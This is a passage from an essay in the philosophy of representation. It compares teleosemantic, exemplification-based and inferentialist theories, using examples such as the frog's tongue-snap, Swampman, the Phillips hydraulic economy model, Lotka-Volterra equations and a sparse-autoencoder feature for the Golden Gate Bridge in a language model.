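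He saw that it can be unclear what a state has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets are then misrepresenting if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but working perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured them for indicating low oxygen by indicating the field's direction, so it doesn't determine which of these is their function.

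Dretske argued that a creature represents a distant thing determinately only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then its state has no fixed list of nearer causes to represent instead. But this would mean that innate perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything, and Dretske later seems to have stopped treating such learning as a general requirement.

Ruth Millikan argues that what a state represents depends on the mechanisms that use it, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, the consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that flick out the tongue when a certain state occurs in the visual system. Their function is to feed the frog, and they fed its ancestors when there was food where the tongue went. According to Millikan, the state therefore represents frog food. This deals with the distance problem, because the food nourished those ancestors and the retinal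 image did not.

Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about creatures called kimu, who are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk straight up to it. Pietroski thinks it is absurd to say that the kimu are looking for a place without snorf, when they may never have seen a snorf and couldn't recognise one. Millikan accepts the conclusion. She replies that a state need not represent what causes it, since a tortoise can recognise food although nobody can see that something is nutritious.

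Karen Neander starts with the state's producer, the frog's visual system. Natural selection can favour a system only for sensitivities it has, and a frog's eyes are sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. So on her theory, the state represents something small, dark and moving. She deals with the distance problem by noting that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

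Fodor's dependence test seems to lead to the same conclusion about the frog as Neander's, since a fly triggers the state only by being small, dark and moving. Other philosophers have proposed mixed answers.

| Account | What the frog's state represents | Is it a mistake to snap at a lead pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor, one-way dependence | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Dretske, function of indicating | No single answer, as with the bacteria | Unsettled |
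| Millikan, consumer's function | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander, producer's function | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Yes |
| Manolo Martínez | A fly | Yes |

On Neander's account, a frog's visual system can still misrepresent things, as it does when a frog with a damaged brain snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Neander also argues that vision scientists need the content she assigns to the frog's state, because they explain how its visual system sorts what it sees. The content Millikan assigns better explains how flicking out the tongue kept frogs alive. Both explanations can be correct, so it's not clear that the state must have only one of these contents. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that this much indeterminacy is acceptable in a frog and needn't extend to human beliefs.

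### Shea's theory

Shea begins with the outcomes a system produces, and calls an outcome a task function if it meets two conditions. The first is that the system must produce it robustly, in response to different kinds of input and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it. A thermostat that senses only temperature would presumably fail too, since Shea doesn't count slightly different temperatures as different kinds of input.

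The second condition is that some process must have stabilised the outcome, meaning that the outcome's past effects have made the system likely to produce it again. Natural selection can do this, and so can learning from feedback, as when a child keeps clapping because it makes her father smile. An outcome can also become stabilised because it helps an individual organism survive. An *E. coli* bacterium that tumbles in a new direction when it meets a harmful chemical survives to tumble again partly because tumbling has saved it before.

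Shea lists these processes instead of giving a more general definition because a general one would include too much. Larry Wright, for example, proposed that an effect of a thing is its function if the thing is there because it has that effect. By that definition, a leak in a gas hose has the function of poisoning people if it persists because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it.

Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation. A robot designed to fetch parcels has that task from its first day. But designers have minds, so design can't explain where content comes from in the first place.

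Next, Shea looks for relations between internal states and the world that the system can exploit. One is structural correspondence. Another is correlation, which he defines much more loosely than Dretske. A state carries correlational information about a condition if the state's occurrence changes the probability of that condition at all:

*P*(condition | state) ≠ *P*(condition).

Half the animals in the sheep example are dogs, so when the state fires, the probability of a dog rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and that of a horse falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The state carries information about both, and about patterns on the retina. Most of these correlations have nothing to do with what the state represents. On Shea's theory, a correlation fixes content only if it directly explains how the system performs its task function.

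Suppose that the sheep runs back to the flock whenever the state fires, whether it has seen, heard or smelled a dog, and that running has kept it alive because dogs attack sheep and horses don't. The correlation with dogs explains why running has worked. The sheep gained nothing by running from horses, and the correlation with patterns on the retina matters only because those patterns usually come from dogs. So the state represents dogs, and the sheep was wrong five times.

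This solves both problems in the example, but it may not make the content fully determinate. Running would have been just as useful if the state represented predators, or dogs in the mood to attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar concern that Shea's account, like Millikan's, may have trouble with overly specific contents. Millikan's critics ask why the frog's state doesn't represent uninfected food.

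Some critics also question whether task functions pick out the right behaviour to explain. Robert Rupert lists many outputs of cognitive systems that don't look like successes or failures. Shea replies that he never intended to explain every output by correct representation, and that his hypothesis about task functions is meant to identify which outputs count as successes.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy. But he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on the usual teleosemantic theories his states are not about anything. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* sets out the objection that Swampman's thoughtful answers to questions seem as clear a case of representing as there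 could be, even though he has no history of selection.

Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman may be mistaken. Water can't exist without H2O, though in 1700 it was natural to think it could. David Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, so a creature that could exist but doesn't is not a counterexample to it.

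Shea agrees that a swamp creature has no content at first, but thinks that it soon acquires some. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has just created. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At that moment nothing makes grapes the goal of either monkey's reaching, even though we want to say that the second monkey misses its target. After a few hours the first monkey has eaten, which has reinforced its way of reaching and helped keep the animal alive, so it now has a task that it can fail at.

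This is much easier to accept than the view that a swamp creature's states would still have no content after a long life of learning. It's less convincing when applied to what Swampman says in his first minute, but Shea doesn't claim that his theory covers beliefs or conscious experience.

Landau and Keren point out that the same question arises for language models, which did not evolve. A theory based only on natural selection would rule out content in them from the start. Shea thinks accounts like his apply to deep neural networks as well as brains, since training can also stabilise outcomes. This leaves open what pre-training and human feedback select for.

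The network equivalent of Swampman would be one whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained network. A copy of a trained network doesn't qualify, because its weights result from training. The swamp network would give exactly the same answers as the trained one. But without further training, it would not learn from its successes as the monkey does, and it is not an organism that could survive because of them. Taken literally, Shea's conditions might mean that it never has any content, unless people kept it running because they liked its answers and that counted as a kind of selection. Many people would find that conclusion harder to believe than his verdict on the monkeys.

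### Turns of the wheel

The robot's drive wheel both moves the robot along the track and turns the dial. Being at station 7 therefore does not cause the dial to read 7, because both are effects of the wheel's turning. On a strictly causal theory, the dial represents turns of the wheel. Dretske's 1981 definition allows the station as a candidate, but it requires a probability of 1. If the wheel slips on one run in a hundred, the probability that the robot is at station 7 when the dial reads 7 is only 0.99, while the probability that the wheel has turned seven times is 1. On either account, the dial was correct on the day of the grease because it showed the number of turns.

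Millikan would determine what the dial represents by looking at the switch, which delivers the robot to its destination only if the dial matches the station. The dial therefore represents stations, and it was wrong that day.

Shea's theory would probably give no content to the original dial, because the robot always starts from station 0 and reaches station 7 in response to just one setting, which is hardly robust. The robot with the subtracting controller is more robust, because it can reach station 7 from either direction. If someone rolls it two stations along the track, the wheel and the dial turn with it, and it drives back.

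Shea describes a similar robot, which also shows how a machine could acquire a task that nobody gave it. Suppose station 7 has a charger, and the robot's destination changes at random until the robot happens to recharge, and then stays fixed. The robot has now learned to get to the charger, and a reading of 7 at station 6 misrepresents where it is. If the wheel had always slipped once on the way there, the robot would have learned to stop at a reading of 8. That reading would then represent station 7, because it gets the robot to its charger.

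### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few directions, or features, from a stock of millions. One feature was active for passages about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and also for photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge.

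The feature doesn't track the bridge the way the sheep's state tracks dogs, though it is natural to say that the feature represents the bridge. If engineers painted the bridge blue tomorrow, nothing in the model would change. The bridge affects the model only through what people have written about it and the pictures they have taken of it, so the distance problem arises again, with a much longer causal chain.

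The English sentence, the Japanese sentence and the photograph are all about the Golden Gate Bridge. This is some reason to include the bridge in the feature's content, as in "this is about the Golden Gate Bridge". A mention of the bridge is a nearer candidate for what the feature tracks, but a photograph doesn't mention anything, so the feature would have to track a disjunction, mentions or photographs. The case for including the bridge resembles Dretske's argument that many routes to one distant thing can make that thing the content, but it doesn't show that the model could keep learning new routes.

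The feature might instead track contexts in which words like "San Francisco" or "suspension" are likely to come next. Language models are first trained to predict the next word, and tracking these contexts is what would have made the feature useful in that training. The choice between the last two candidates is much like the dispute about the frog. Neander's approach favours what the feature responds to, while Millikan's favours what must be true for later layers to use the feature successfully.

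Experiments can partly settle this dispute, unlike the one about the frog. One text might end "The most famous bridge in San Francisco is the", just before the bridge's name appears. Another might end "She drove across the Golden Gate Bridge and then rang her dentist about her", where the name has already appeared but the next word is more likely to be "tooth". If a feature were active at the end of the first text but not when the name appeared in the second, it would be tracking what comes next. The opposite pattern would mean that it was tracking mentions.

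Arad and colleagues (2025) studied a similar distinction in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They compared how well features capture patterns in a model's input with how clearly they affect its output, and found that few features score highly on both. A feature named after the texts that activate it may therefore do little to make the model write about that subject. The Golden Gate feature looks like an exception, but its effect on the output was shown at ten times its normal maximum, which is weak evidence about what it does at ordinary strength.

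Whether the feature is in error when researchers hold it at a high value depends on what it represents. If it represents that the text is about the bridge, it misrepresents a conversation about recipes. But if it represents that words about the bridge are coming, it is correct, because switching it on makes the model write them.

All of this assumes that the feature is a single vehicle that the model itself uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that. It reports that larger autoencoders can pick up features that smaller ones miss, and that some features break down into others. A feature for Einstein broke down into features such as scientists and Germany. If the Golden Gate feature also breaks down, perhaps into one feature for bridges and one for San Francisco, later layers may be using those parts separately. The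 parts would then be the vehicles, and on a tracking account, we would have to work out what each of them tracks.

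## What does exemplification add to representation?

On a tracking account, a sheep's brain state can represent dogs without being anything like a dog. A card of royal blue paint in a shop, by contrast, stands for royal blue partly by being royal blue. Nelson Goodman called this exemplification, and he and Catherine Elgin used it to explain how pictures represent people and things. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen later built an account of scientific models on it.

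### Pictures of unicorns

A picture of Winston Churchill denotes Churchill, meaning that it refers to him, as his name does. A picture of a unicorn can't denote a unicorn, because there are none. Goodman concluded that "picture of" is ambiguous. It can specify what a picture denotes, or only what kind of picture it is, much as "desk" specifies a kind of furniture. To avoid confusion, he used "unicorn-picture" for any picture that shows a unicorn, whether or not it denotes anything.

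A picture can also show one kind of thing and denote another. A famous caricature of Churchill is a bulldog-picture that denotes a man. Frigg and Nguyen give a scientific example in *Scientific Representation* (2022). Police in Chicago have used epidemiological models to study crime, and a model used this way is an epidemic-representation that denotes crime.

James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether is an ether-representation, but it isn't a representation *of* anything, because there is no ether for it to denote. Physicists could still study the model to work out what an ether would be like. This distinction gives a simple answer to the problem of missing targets, which troubled theories based on similarity.

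### Samples

An object exemplifies a property if it both has the property and refers to it. A royal blue paint card in a shop is also rectangular and weighs ten grams, but it refers only to its colour, so it exemplifies royal blue and not its shape or weight. The words "royal blue" refer to the colour without having it, so they don't exemplify it.

Nothing about the card itself makes its colour more important than its shape. In a geometry lesson, the same card could exemplify being rectangular. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *The Turn of the Valve*, therefore define exemplification relative to a context. The object must have the property, the property must be relevant in that context, and people in that context must be able to find out that the object has it. A royal blue card too small to see would not exemplify royal blue in a paint shop. They use "context" to mean roughly a group of researchers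 with certain questions, methods and standards, and they doubt that anyone can define it more exactly.

Elgin combined denotation and exemplification to explain how one thing represents another *as* something. The caricature denotes Churchill. It is also a bulldog-picture, and it exemplifies properties we associate with bulldogs, such as relentlessness. It imputes these properties, or related ones, to Churchill, and so represents him as a bulldog. If he was not relentless, the caricature misrepresents him.

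A sheet of paper can't literally be relentless. Goodman and Elgin said that it has such properties metaphorically, in the way that a grey painting can be sad. This is plausible for art, but Frigg and Nguyen wanted a more definite account for science.

### An economy made of water

Frigg and Nguyen's main example is a hydraulic machine that the economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built around 1950. Water flows through its pipes and Perspex tanks to show how money flows through an economy. Frigg and Nguyen imagine economists at Guatemala's central bank using it in 1953, after an American chewing-gum company has threatened to stop buying Guatemalan gum. The economists close the valve marked "exports". The flow marked "income" falls, water rises in a tank marked "surplus balances", and a pen recording the interest rate moves down. There are records that the bank bought a machine, but no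 public record of how the bank used it.

According to Frigg and Nguyen, Phillips's system of pipes and tanks is a model of an economy because its users interpret it as one. An interpretation pairs properties of the object with properties of the kind of thing it models, and includes a rule for converting between their quantities. For example, Phillips suggested letting one cubic inch of water stand for a hundred tons of a commodity. If a tank gains three cubic inches, the stocks in the model grow by 300 tons. The machine doesn't literally gain 300 tons, but it does under the interpretation, and Frigg and Nguyen allow a model to exemplify properties that it has only in this sense.

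The same machine could be a model of an education system if its users took the tanks to be schools and the water to be students. Users can also extend an interpretation. The machine often leaked onto the floor, and economists treated this as a fault until some decided that the leak represented money flowing into the black market. Users never gave an economic meaning to the motor that pumps the water back to the top, although the machine wouldn't work without it.

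Frigg and Nguyen call their account DEKI, after its four conditions. A model *M* is an object together with an interpretation, and it represents a target *T* if and only if:

1. *M* denotes *T* (denotation).
2. *M* exemplifies certain properties, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ (exemplification).
3. *M* comes with a key, which converts these into a set of properties *Q*₁ to *Q*ₘ (keying-up).
4. *M* imputes at least one of the properties *Q*₁ to *Q*ₘ to *T* (imputation).

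The interpretation turns facts about water into facts about a model economy, and the key turns those into claims about Guatemala. Suppose the interest rate in the model settles at 5 percent after the economists close the valve. The machine had a margin of error of about 4 percent, so a sensible key would convert this rate into an interval from 4.8 to 5.2 percent. The economists then impute an interest rate in that interval to Guatemala.

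Denotation makes representation run one way in this account, since the machine denotes the economy and not the reverse. Frigg and Nguyen say much less about how a model comes to denote its target. They suggest that models often get their denotation from language, so that the machine denotes whatever the words "the Guatemalan economy" denote. They leave the question of how words denote to philosophers of language.

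### A key for a model ship

A key can be much more complicated than a margin of error. Suppose a shipbuilder tows a 1:100 model of a liner through a tank to find out how powerful the liner's engine must be. William Froude, a British engineer, worked out how to do this in the nineteenth century. He found that a ship and its model make the same pattern of waves only when their speeds are related by

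*V*(ship) = *V*(model) × √(*L*(ship) / *L*(model)),

where *L* is length. The liner is 100 times as long as the model and the square root of 100 is 10, so 1 m/s in the tank corresponds to 10 m/s at sea.

The shipbuilder also has to convert the water's resistance. Froude divided it into friction along the hull and resistance from making waves. He towed planks with different surfaces and arrived at a formula for friction, *f* × *S* × *V*^1.825, where *S* is the hull's wetted area, *V* is its speed, and *f* depends on its length and roughness. Suppose the model meets a total resistance of 0.8 newtons at 1 m/s, and the formula gives 0.3 newtons of friction. The other 0.5 newtons must come from making waves.

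At corresponding speeds, wave-making resistance is proportional to the amount of water a hull displaces. The liner is 100 times as long, wide and deep as the model, so it displaces 100³, or a million, times as much water. At 10 m/s its wave-making resistance is therefore 500,000 newtons. Frigg and Nguyen call this conversion the key. If the shipbuilder had multiplied the model's resistance of 0.5 newtons by 100, the ratio of the lengths, she would have got 50 newtons.

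Friction grows by a different factor, so she has to calculate it separately. The liner's wetted area is 10,000 times the model's, and 10^1.825 is about 67. If *f* stayed the same, the liner's friction would be about 670,000 times the model's, or roughly 200,000 newtons. The engine would then have to overcome about 700,000 newtons in all.

This would be hard to describe as finding a similarity between the model and the liner, though both have the same shape and make the same waves. Some keys don't involve resemblance at all. A chemist can tell from red litmus paper that a liquid is acidic, but redness is nothing like acidity.

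### Models that are wrong on purpose

Scientists also use models that they know to be false in some respects, and Frigg and Nguyen think keys explain how they learn from them. They imagine someone planning a film stunt in which a car jumps across a half-open drawbridge. The planner models the car as a sphere moving through a vacuum. If the bridge is *l* metres long and each half rises at an angle α, the gap is *l*(1 − cos α), and the lowest speed that gets the sphere across is

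*v* = √(*g* *l* (1 − cos α) / sin 2α),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 60-metre bridge with its halves at 30 degrees, the gap is about 8 metres and the speed about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h.

A real car meets air resistance, so it would be a mistake to impute exactly this speed to it. Frigg and Nguyen suggest a limit key, for which we imagine a series of models with less and less air resistance. If their paths get closer and closer to the path in the vacuum, a car that meets only a little resistance will follow nearly the same path as the sphere. The planner can infer that the car needs a speed of about 9.5 m/s, and should add a safety margin.

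This reasoning fails if the behaviour changes abruptly when the resistance reaches zero. Suppose some quantity were 1 in every model with any air resistance and 2 in the model with none. The vacuum model would then be wrong about that quantity however thin the air was. One can prove that the path of a sphere under a standard law of air resistance has no such jump. But cars aren't spheres and bridges aren't perfectly flat, and nobody could check every such simplification. Frigg and Nguyen accept that scientists have to rely on background knowledge and assume that the other limits have no such jumps either.

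If the planner had measured the angle wrongly, the stunt driver might land in the river, but the model would still represent the bridge, because imputing a property to a target doesn't require the target to have it. A model can also be partly accurate, if the target has only some of the imputed properties.

### Does the account allow bad inferences?

A careless shipbuilder who multiplies by 100 also has a model that denotes the liner, exemplifies a resistance, comes with a key and imputes something to the liner. Her inference is bad, but it meets all four conditions as well as Froude's does. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord objected in 2022 that DEKI can't distinguish justified inferences about a target from unjustified ones. They think an analysis of representation must rule out the unjustified ones, and that DEKI therefore fails the test of surrogative reasoning, which Frigg and Nguyen themselves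 accept.

Frigg and Nguyen (2022) defended their account in *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification*, and the title suggests that they think the objection puts justification in the wrong place. They argue similarly in their book that a model, like a sentence, can ascribe a property to something that lacks it, and that whether there is good reason to believe the ascription is a separate question. For example, the sentence "Italy is north of Germany" represents Italy as being north of Germany, even though there is no good reason to believe it.

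Frigg and Nguyen seem to be right about the careless shipbuilder. If her model didn't represent the liner as meeting 50 newtons of resistance, she would not have got anything wrong. But their reply makes DEKI less informative about why models are useful. Even the salt shaker would meet all four conditions if the diners read Madagascar's position off its place beside the pepper mill. A towing tank is worth building because of the evidence for Froude's key, and Frigg and Nguyen say that philosophers can't supply the keys. Their account explains what a scientist claims by using a model, but the scientist still has to show that the claim is likely to be true.

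Millson and Risjord also helped develop a rival theory meant to explain representation in terms of justified inferences. Sartori argues in *Smugglers of reference* that this theory also needs denotation.

### States that nobody interprets

Like other accounts of scientific models, DEKI relies on a user. Frigg and Nguyen note that, strictly speaking, the user does the imputing, not the model. The account therefore can't be applied without changes to states inside a brain or a neural network.

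An internal state seldom has the properties we want it to represent. For example, a feature for fur isn't furry. Structural properties are better candidates for exemplification, and *The Turn of the Valve* explicitly allows an object to exemplify them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the activations for different character counts lie along a curve in the same order as the counts. But to exemplify that order, the activations would also have to refer to it.

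Perhaps a consumer, such as the attention heads that compare the count with the line width, could take the place of a user. These heads respond to positions along the curve and ignore many other properties of the activations, which is a little like a context that selects one property and gives people access to it. But a thermostat's switch also responds to how far the metal strip bends and not to its colour, and it would be odd to say that the strip refers to its own bend. If we called this reference anyway, saying that the activations exemplify an order they share with the counts would add very little to saying that the model exploits a structural correspondence.

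The philosopher Keith Lehrer has applied the idea of a sample to the mind. On his view, someone who attends to a sensation, such as the look of a certain shade of red, can use it as a sample that stands for sensations of that kind, even if she has no word for the shade. Unlike the feature for fur, her sensation has the property it is a sample of. It also needs no outside interpreter, because she uses the sample herself.

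Lehrer's view is attractive for conscious experience but harder to extend to other states, since a thought about Madagascar isn't a sample of Madagascar. His account also relies on the person's ability to attend to her sensation and generalise from it. A theory of what makes brain states or activations represent things can't assume such abilities. To apply the account to a network, one would first have to explain what it is for the network to use one of its states as a sample, without assuming that the state has content.

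The published work on DEKI doesn't settle whether this is possible. The further applications that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions are to model organisms, which scientists interpret just as they interpret model ships. *Representation and Artefactualism* (Sartori 2026) also relies on exemplification, together with functions that correct for a model's idealisations, but it too is about scientific modelling, so none of this work is evidence that activations exemplify anything.

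An engineer watching the robot's dial can use it as a model in Frigg and Nguyen's sense. She takes it to denote the robot, interprets its readings as stations and ignores its colour and weight. If her key leaves the numbers unchanged, then on the day of the grease the dial falsely represents the robot as being at station 7. If she has noticed the grease, she might use a key that converts 7 into "station 6 or 7", which makes the same reading accurate.

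If the engineer goes home, nothing in the switch makes the dial refer to its own steps or denote the robot. Perhaps the designer settled both in advance by numbering the dial to match the stations, but nobody did the same for a network's activations. Millikan's verdict that the dial was wrong doesn't depend on anyone watching it. On Frigg and Nguyen's account, a dial that nobody had ever interpreted would represent nothing, so it could not be wrong.

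## Is supporting inferences enough for representation?

Frigg and Nguyen first explain what makes a machine full of water a representation of Guatemala's economy, and then how economists can use it to draw conclusions about Guatemala. Inferentialists start instead with the conclusions people draw and explain representation in terms of them.

Philosophers use the name "inferentialism" for two different views. Inferentialism about scientific models holds that a model represents something because people can use it to draw inferences about that thing. Inferential role semantics, a theory of words and thoughts, holds that a state gets its content from the inferences it takes part in inside a system. For example, the belief that it is raining combines with a dislike of getting wet and leads someone to take an umbrella. Hikers can draw inferences from a map, but no inferences take place inside it.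 A network's activations may take part in inferences inside the network without letting people draw any from them.

### Working something out with a model

In 1997 R. I. G. Hughes suggested looking for three activities when people use a model: denotation, demonstration and interpretation. One of his examples is a diagram of Galileo's. In a modern version, the base of a right-angled triangle denotes ten seconds, and its height denotes a speed of 20 m/s, which a ball reaches by speeding up steadily from rest. The demonstration uses geometry to show that the triangle has the same area as a rectangle with the same base and half the height. The interpretation takes area to stand for distance, and only this step yields a conclusion about the ball, which is that it travels as far as one moving at a steady 10 m/s, or 100 metres.

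The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Hughes for saying little about what interpretation involves. But he meant only to suggest that looking for denotation, demonstration and interpretation would give some insight into how a model represents, not to define representation.

Mauricio Suárez proposes that a model represents a target only if it meets two conditions. Its "representational force" must point to the target, meaning that it leads competent and informed users to think about the target. It must also allow them to draw specific inferences about the target that an arbitrary sign would not support. People can use a street map of Lisbon to work out how to walk from the castle to the river, but they can't work this out from the name "Lisbon", even though the name leads them to think about the city.

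Suárez calls his account deflationary in two senses. He gives necessary conditions for representation without looking for sufficient ones, and he denies that there is anything deeper beneath these surface features. He compares this to deflationary theories of truth. According to some of these theories, calling the sentence "snow is white" true adds nothing to saying that snow is white.

The account easily passes several of the usual tests. A model can misrepresent, because inferences can have false conclusions. It can also represent something that doesn't exist, as when a model of the ether leads physicists to think about the ether. And representation has a direction, since the map directs people's thoughts to Lisbon but not normally the other way round.

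Gabriele Contessa objected that Suárez's account doesn't explain how users draw the inferences. Suárez can reply that any general explanation would have to appeal to deeper features that he thinks don't exist. This reply is less evasive than it sounds, because a deflationist about truth similarly leaves it to physicists to explain why snow is white. Suárez can leave it to Froude to explain why a towing tank is informative about liners. But his account allows that every successful model may depend on some substantial relation to its target, such as a similarity in one case and a causal connection in another.

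Contessa proposes that a model represents a target for a user if and only if the user interprets the model in terms of the target. The user takes the model to denote the target, each relevant object in the model to denote exactly one object in the target, and each relevant property or relation to denote one of the same type. On a metro map, for instance, dots denote stations and a red line joining two dots denotes a direct service. The proposal explains why a passenger can infer from the red line that she won't have to change trains, but it has more trouble with error. If the map includes a station that was never built, one dot denotes nothing, and on a strict reading of Contessa's conditions the map does not represent the network at all.

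### Five conditions on a justified inference

In *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto* (2022), Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord try to explain the inferences without relying on similarity, shared structure or denotation. Their view, which they call thoroughgoing inferentialism, holds that a model represents a target if and only if the model has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. These consequences come from inferences of the form "the model says that *P*, so *C*", where *C* is a claim about the target.

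Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra discovered independently. If *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators,

*dx*/*dt* = α*x* − β*xy*

*dy*/*dt* = δ*xy* − γ*y*.

The prey multiply at a rate α and die when they meet predators, at a rate set by β. The predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by δ, and die off at a rate γ. The number of prey, *x*, stays constant when the number of predators, *y*, is α/β. The number of predators stays constant when *x* = γ/δ. If α is 0.5, β is 0.01, γ is 0.4 and δ is 0.0002, both populations stay constant at 50 predators and 2,000 prey.

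Volterra wanted to know why predatory fish had become relatively common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was little fishing. If fishing removes both kinds of fish at a rate of 0.1, α falls to 0.4 and γ rises to 0.5, so the balance moves to 40 predators and 2,500 prey. When fishing stops, the balance returns to 50 predators and 2,000 prey, so in the model a pause in fishing favours predators.

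To justify a conclusion about real fish, scientists need more than this calculation. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord list five conditions:

1. **Relevance:** the conclusion answers a question that the scientists are asking about the target.
2. **Characterisation:** they have interpreted the parts of the model appropriately, for example by taking *x* as a population of prey.
3. **Measurement:** reliable measurements of the target have supplied values for the model.
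4. **Derivation:** *P* follows from the model, given this interpretation and these values.
5. **No defeaters:** no facts refute *C* or undercut the step from "the model says that *P*" to *C*.

This is a useful description of what scientists argue about. Ecologists disputed the second condition, for instance, because α*x* lets prey multiply without limit when there are no predators. But measurement doesn't seem necessary in every case. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord say that all five conditions are necessary, but also that a general conclusion about whether a balance exists needs no measurements. Sartori points out in *Smugglers of reference* that nobody tested Volterra's original model against data.

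According to Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, "represents" works somewhat like "true". Someone who says "everything the pilot told you is true" endorses all of the pilot's statements without repeating them. Similarly, a scientist who says that a model represents the lynxes and rabbits of nineteenth-century Canada endorses a set of inferences from the model to those animals. When ecologists fitted the model's equations to the Hudson's Bay Company's pelt records, the results were sometimes so bad that they seemed to show rabbits eating lynxes. On this account, a poor representation supports few true conclusions that matter to the inquiry, and a model that supports none doesn't represent the target.

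### The smuggling objection

Critics suspect that inferentialists rely on representation without admitting it. Interpreting *x* as "rabbit population" doesn't determine which rabbits the model is about. Scientists must already have a target in mind to decide whether the model's results are relevant, or whether a simplification distorts them. Sartori concludes that the five conditions presuppose that the model denotes the target.

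Khalifa, Millson and Risjord reply that they need to assume only that words refer. The scientists use the words "rabbits in Canada" while building the model, and those words refer to rabbits in Canada. Relying on this isn't circular, because their theory explains how models represent, not how words do. Sartori answers that if scientists constantly mention a target while building and using a model, this is strong evidence that the model denotes the target, even if nobody says so.

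The two sides are closer than they appear. Frigg and Nguyen also suggest that models often borrow their denotation from words, and Sartori needs only a minimal kind of denotation, which people can establish by decree. They still disagree, mostly about whether this denotation explains the inferences or is explained by them, but neither answer helps much with a brain state that nobody has described.

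Sartori's other examples are harder to dismiss. Astronomers worked on the steady-state model of the universe, which has no Big Bang, for nearly twenty years without knowing whether its predictions were right. They used it to produce hypotheses to test, so they didn't have to endorse those hypotheses as justified in order to represent the universe with it. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord could reply that a model needs only some justified consequences, and the steady-state model may have had some. But then it would be a matter of luck whether an untested model represents anything. It seems better to say that such a model represents its target from the start and that scientists find out later whether it does so accurately.

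Sartori also argues that the theory gives a model too many targets. People can infer a great deal about human hands from a hammer, and about Volterra's mathematical ability from his equations, but the hammer doesn't represent hands and the equations don't represent Volterra. A natural reply is that the inferences must start from what the model "says", which doesn't include anything about Volterra. But "says" sounds like another word for "represents". If "the model says that *P*" means only that *P* follows from the equations once someone has interpreted them, then the interpretation limits the model to fish, and the reply works only because someone has chosen what the equations are about.

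### Content from a role inside a system

Inferential role semantics doesn't rely on a user in this way. In the 1950s Wilfrid Sellars argued that to say what a word means is to say what role it plays. The German word "rot" means red because German speakers use it much as English speakers use "red". They say it when they see a tomato, conclude from it that the tomato has a colour, and act on it when a traffic light changes. Sellars therefore included moves from perception into language and from language into action in a word's role, as well as moves from one sentence to another.

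The view is most plausible for logical words. If someone infers "*A* and *B*" from *A* together with *B*, and infers each of them from "*A* and *B*", that seems to be enough for her to mean "and". Her thought doesn't also have to resemble or track an object that "and" names.

Gilbert Harman applied the idea to thoughts, and took their roles to include their connections with things outside the head. Ned Block restricted the role to what happens inside the head and added a second factor for reference. He was responding to Putnam's example of a distant planet with a liquid just like water except in its chemical composition. A person there might reason about "water" exactly as we do, although her thoughts are about a different liquid. On Block's view, the role her thoughts share with ours explains why she behaves as we do, and the second factor explains the difference in reference.

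Robert Brandom describes inferential roles in terms of speakers' obligations to one another. Someone who says that a ball is red commits herself to its being coloured and gives up any right to say that it is green all over. A trained parrot might squawk "red" at red things just as reliably as a person, but it doesn't treat anything as following from this, so Brandom concludes that its squawk doesn't express the concept red. On a simple tracking account, the squawk would represent redness just as well as a person's word does.

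These philosophers all need an account of inference that doesn't already assume content. People normally distinguish an inference from a mere association by saying that the conclusion follows from what the premises mean. Thinking of salt may make someone think of pepper without her inferring one from the other. Brandom appeals to the rules that speakers hold one another to, which is hard to apply to states inside one head because neurons don't hold one another to rules. Harman and Block can describe roles in terms of causes, which suits brains and networks better, but they must still explain which causal steps count as inferences.

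### Would any two systems share a content?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in the early 1990s that inferential role semantics leads to holism, the view that each content depends on all the others in the system. Suppose Ann infers "it barks" from "it's a dog", but Ben doesn't, because he has met a basenji, a kind of dog that rarely barks. If every inference contributes to meaning, they mean different things by "dog". Both also infer "it's an animal" from "it's a dog", so the difference spreads to "animal", and from there to "plant" and "alive". Ann and Ben end up sharing no contents, so they don't even disagree about whether dogs bark.

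The problem would be worse for neural networks than for Ann and Ben. One more training step slightly changes the way many of a network's states affect one another, so it could change the content of all of them. Researchers who say they have found the same feature in two networks would always be wrong.

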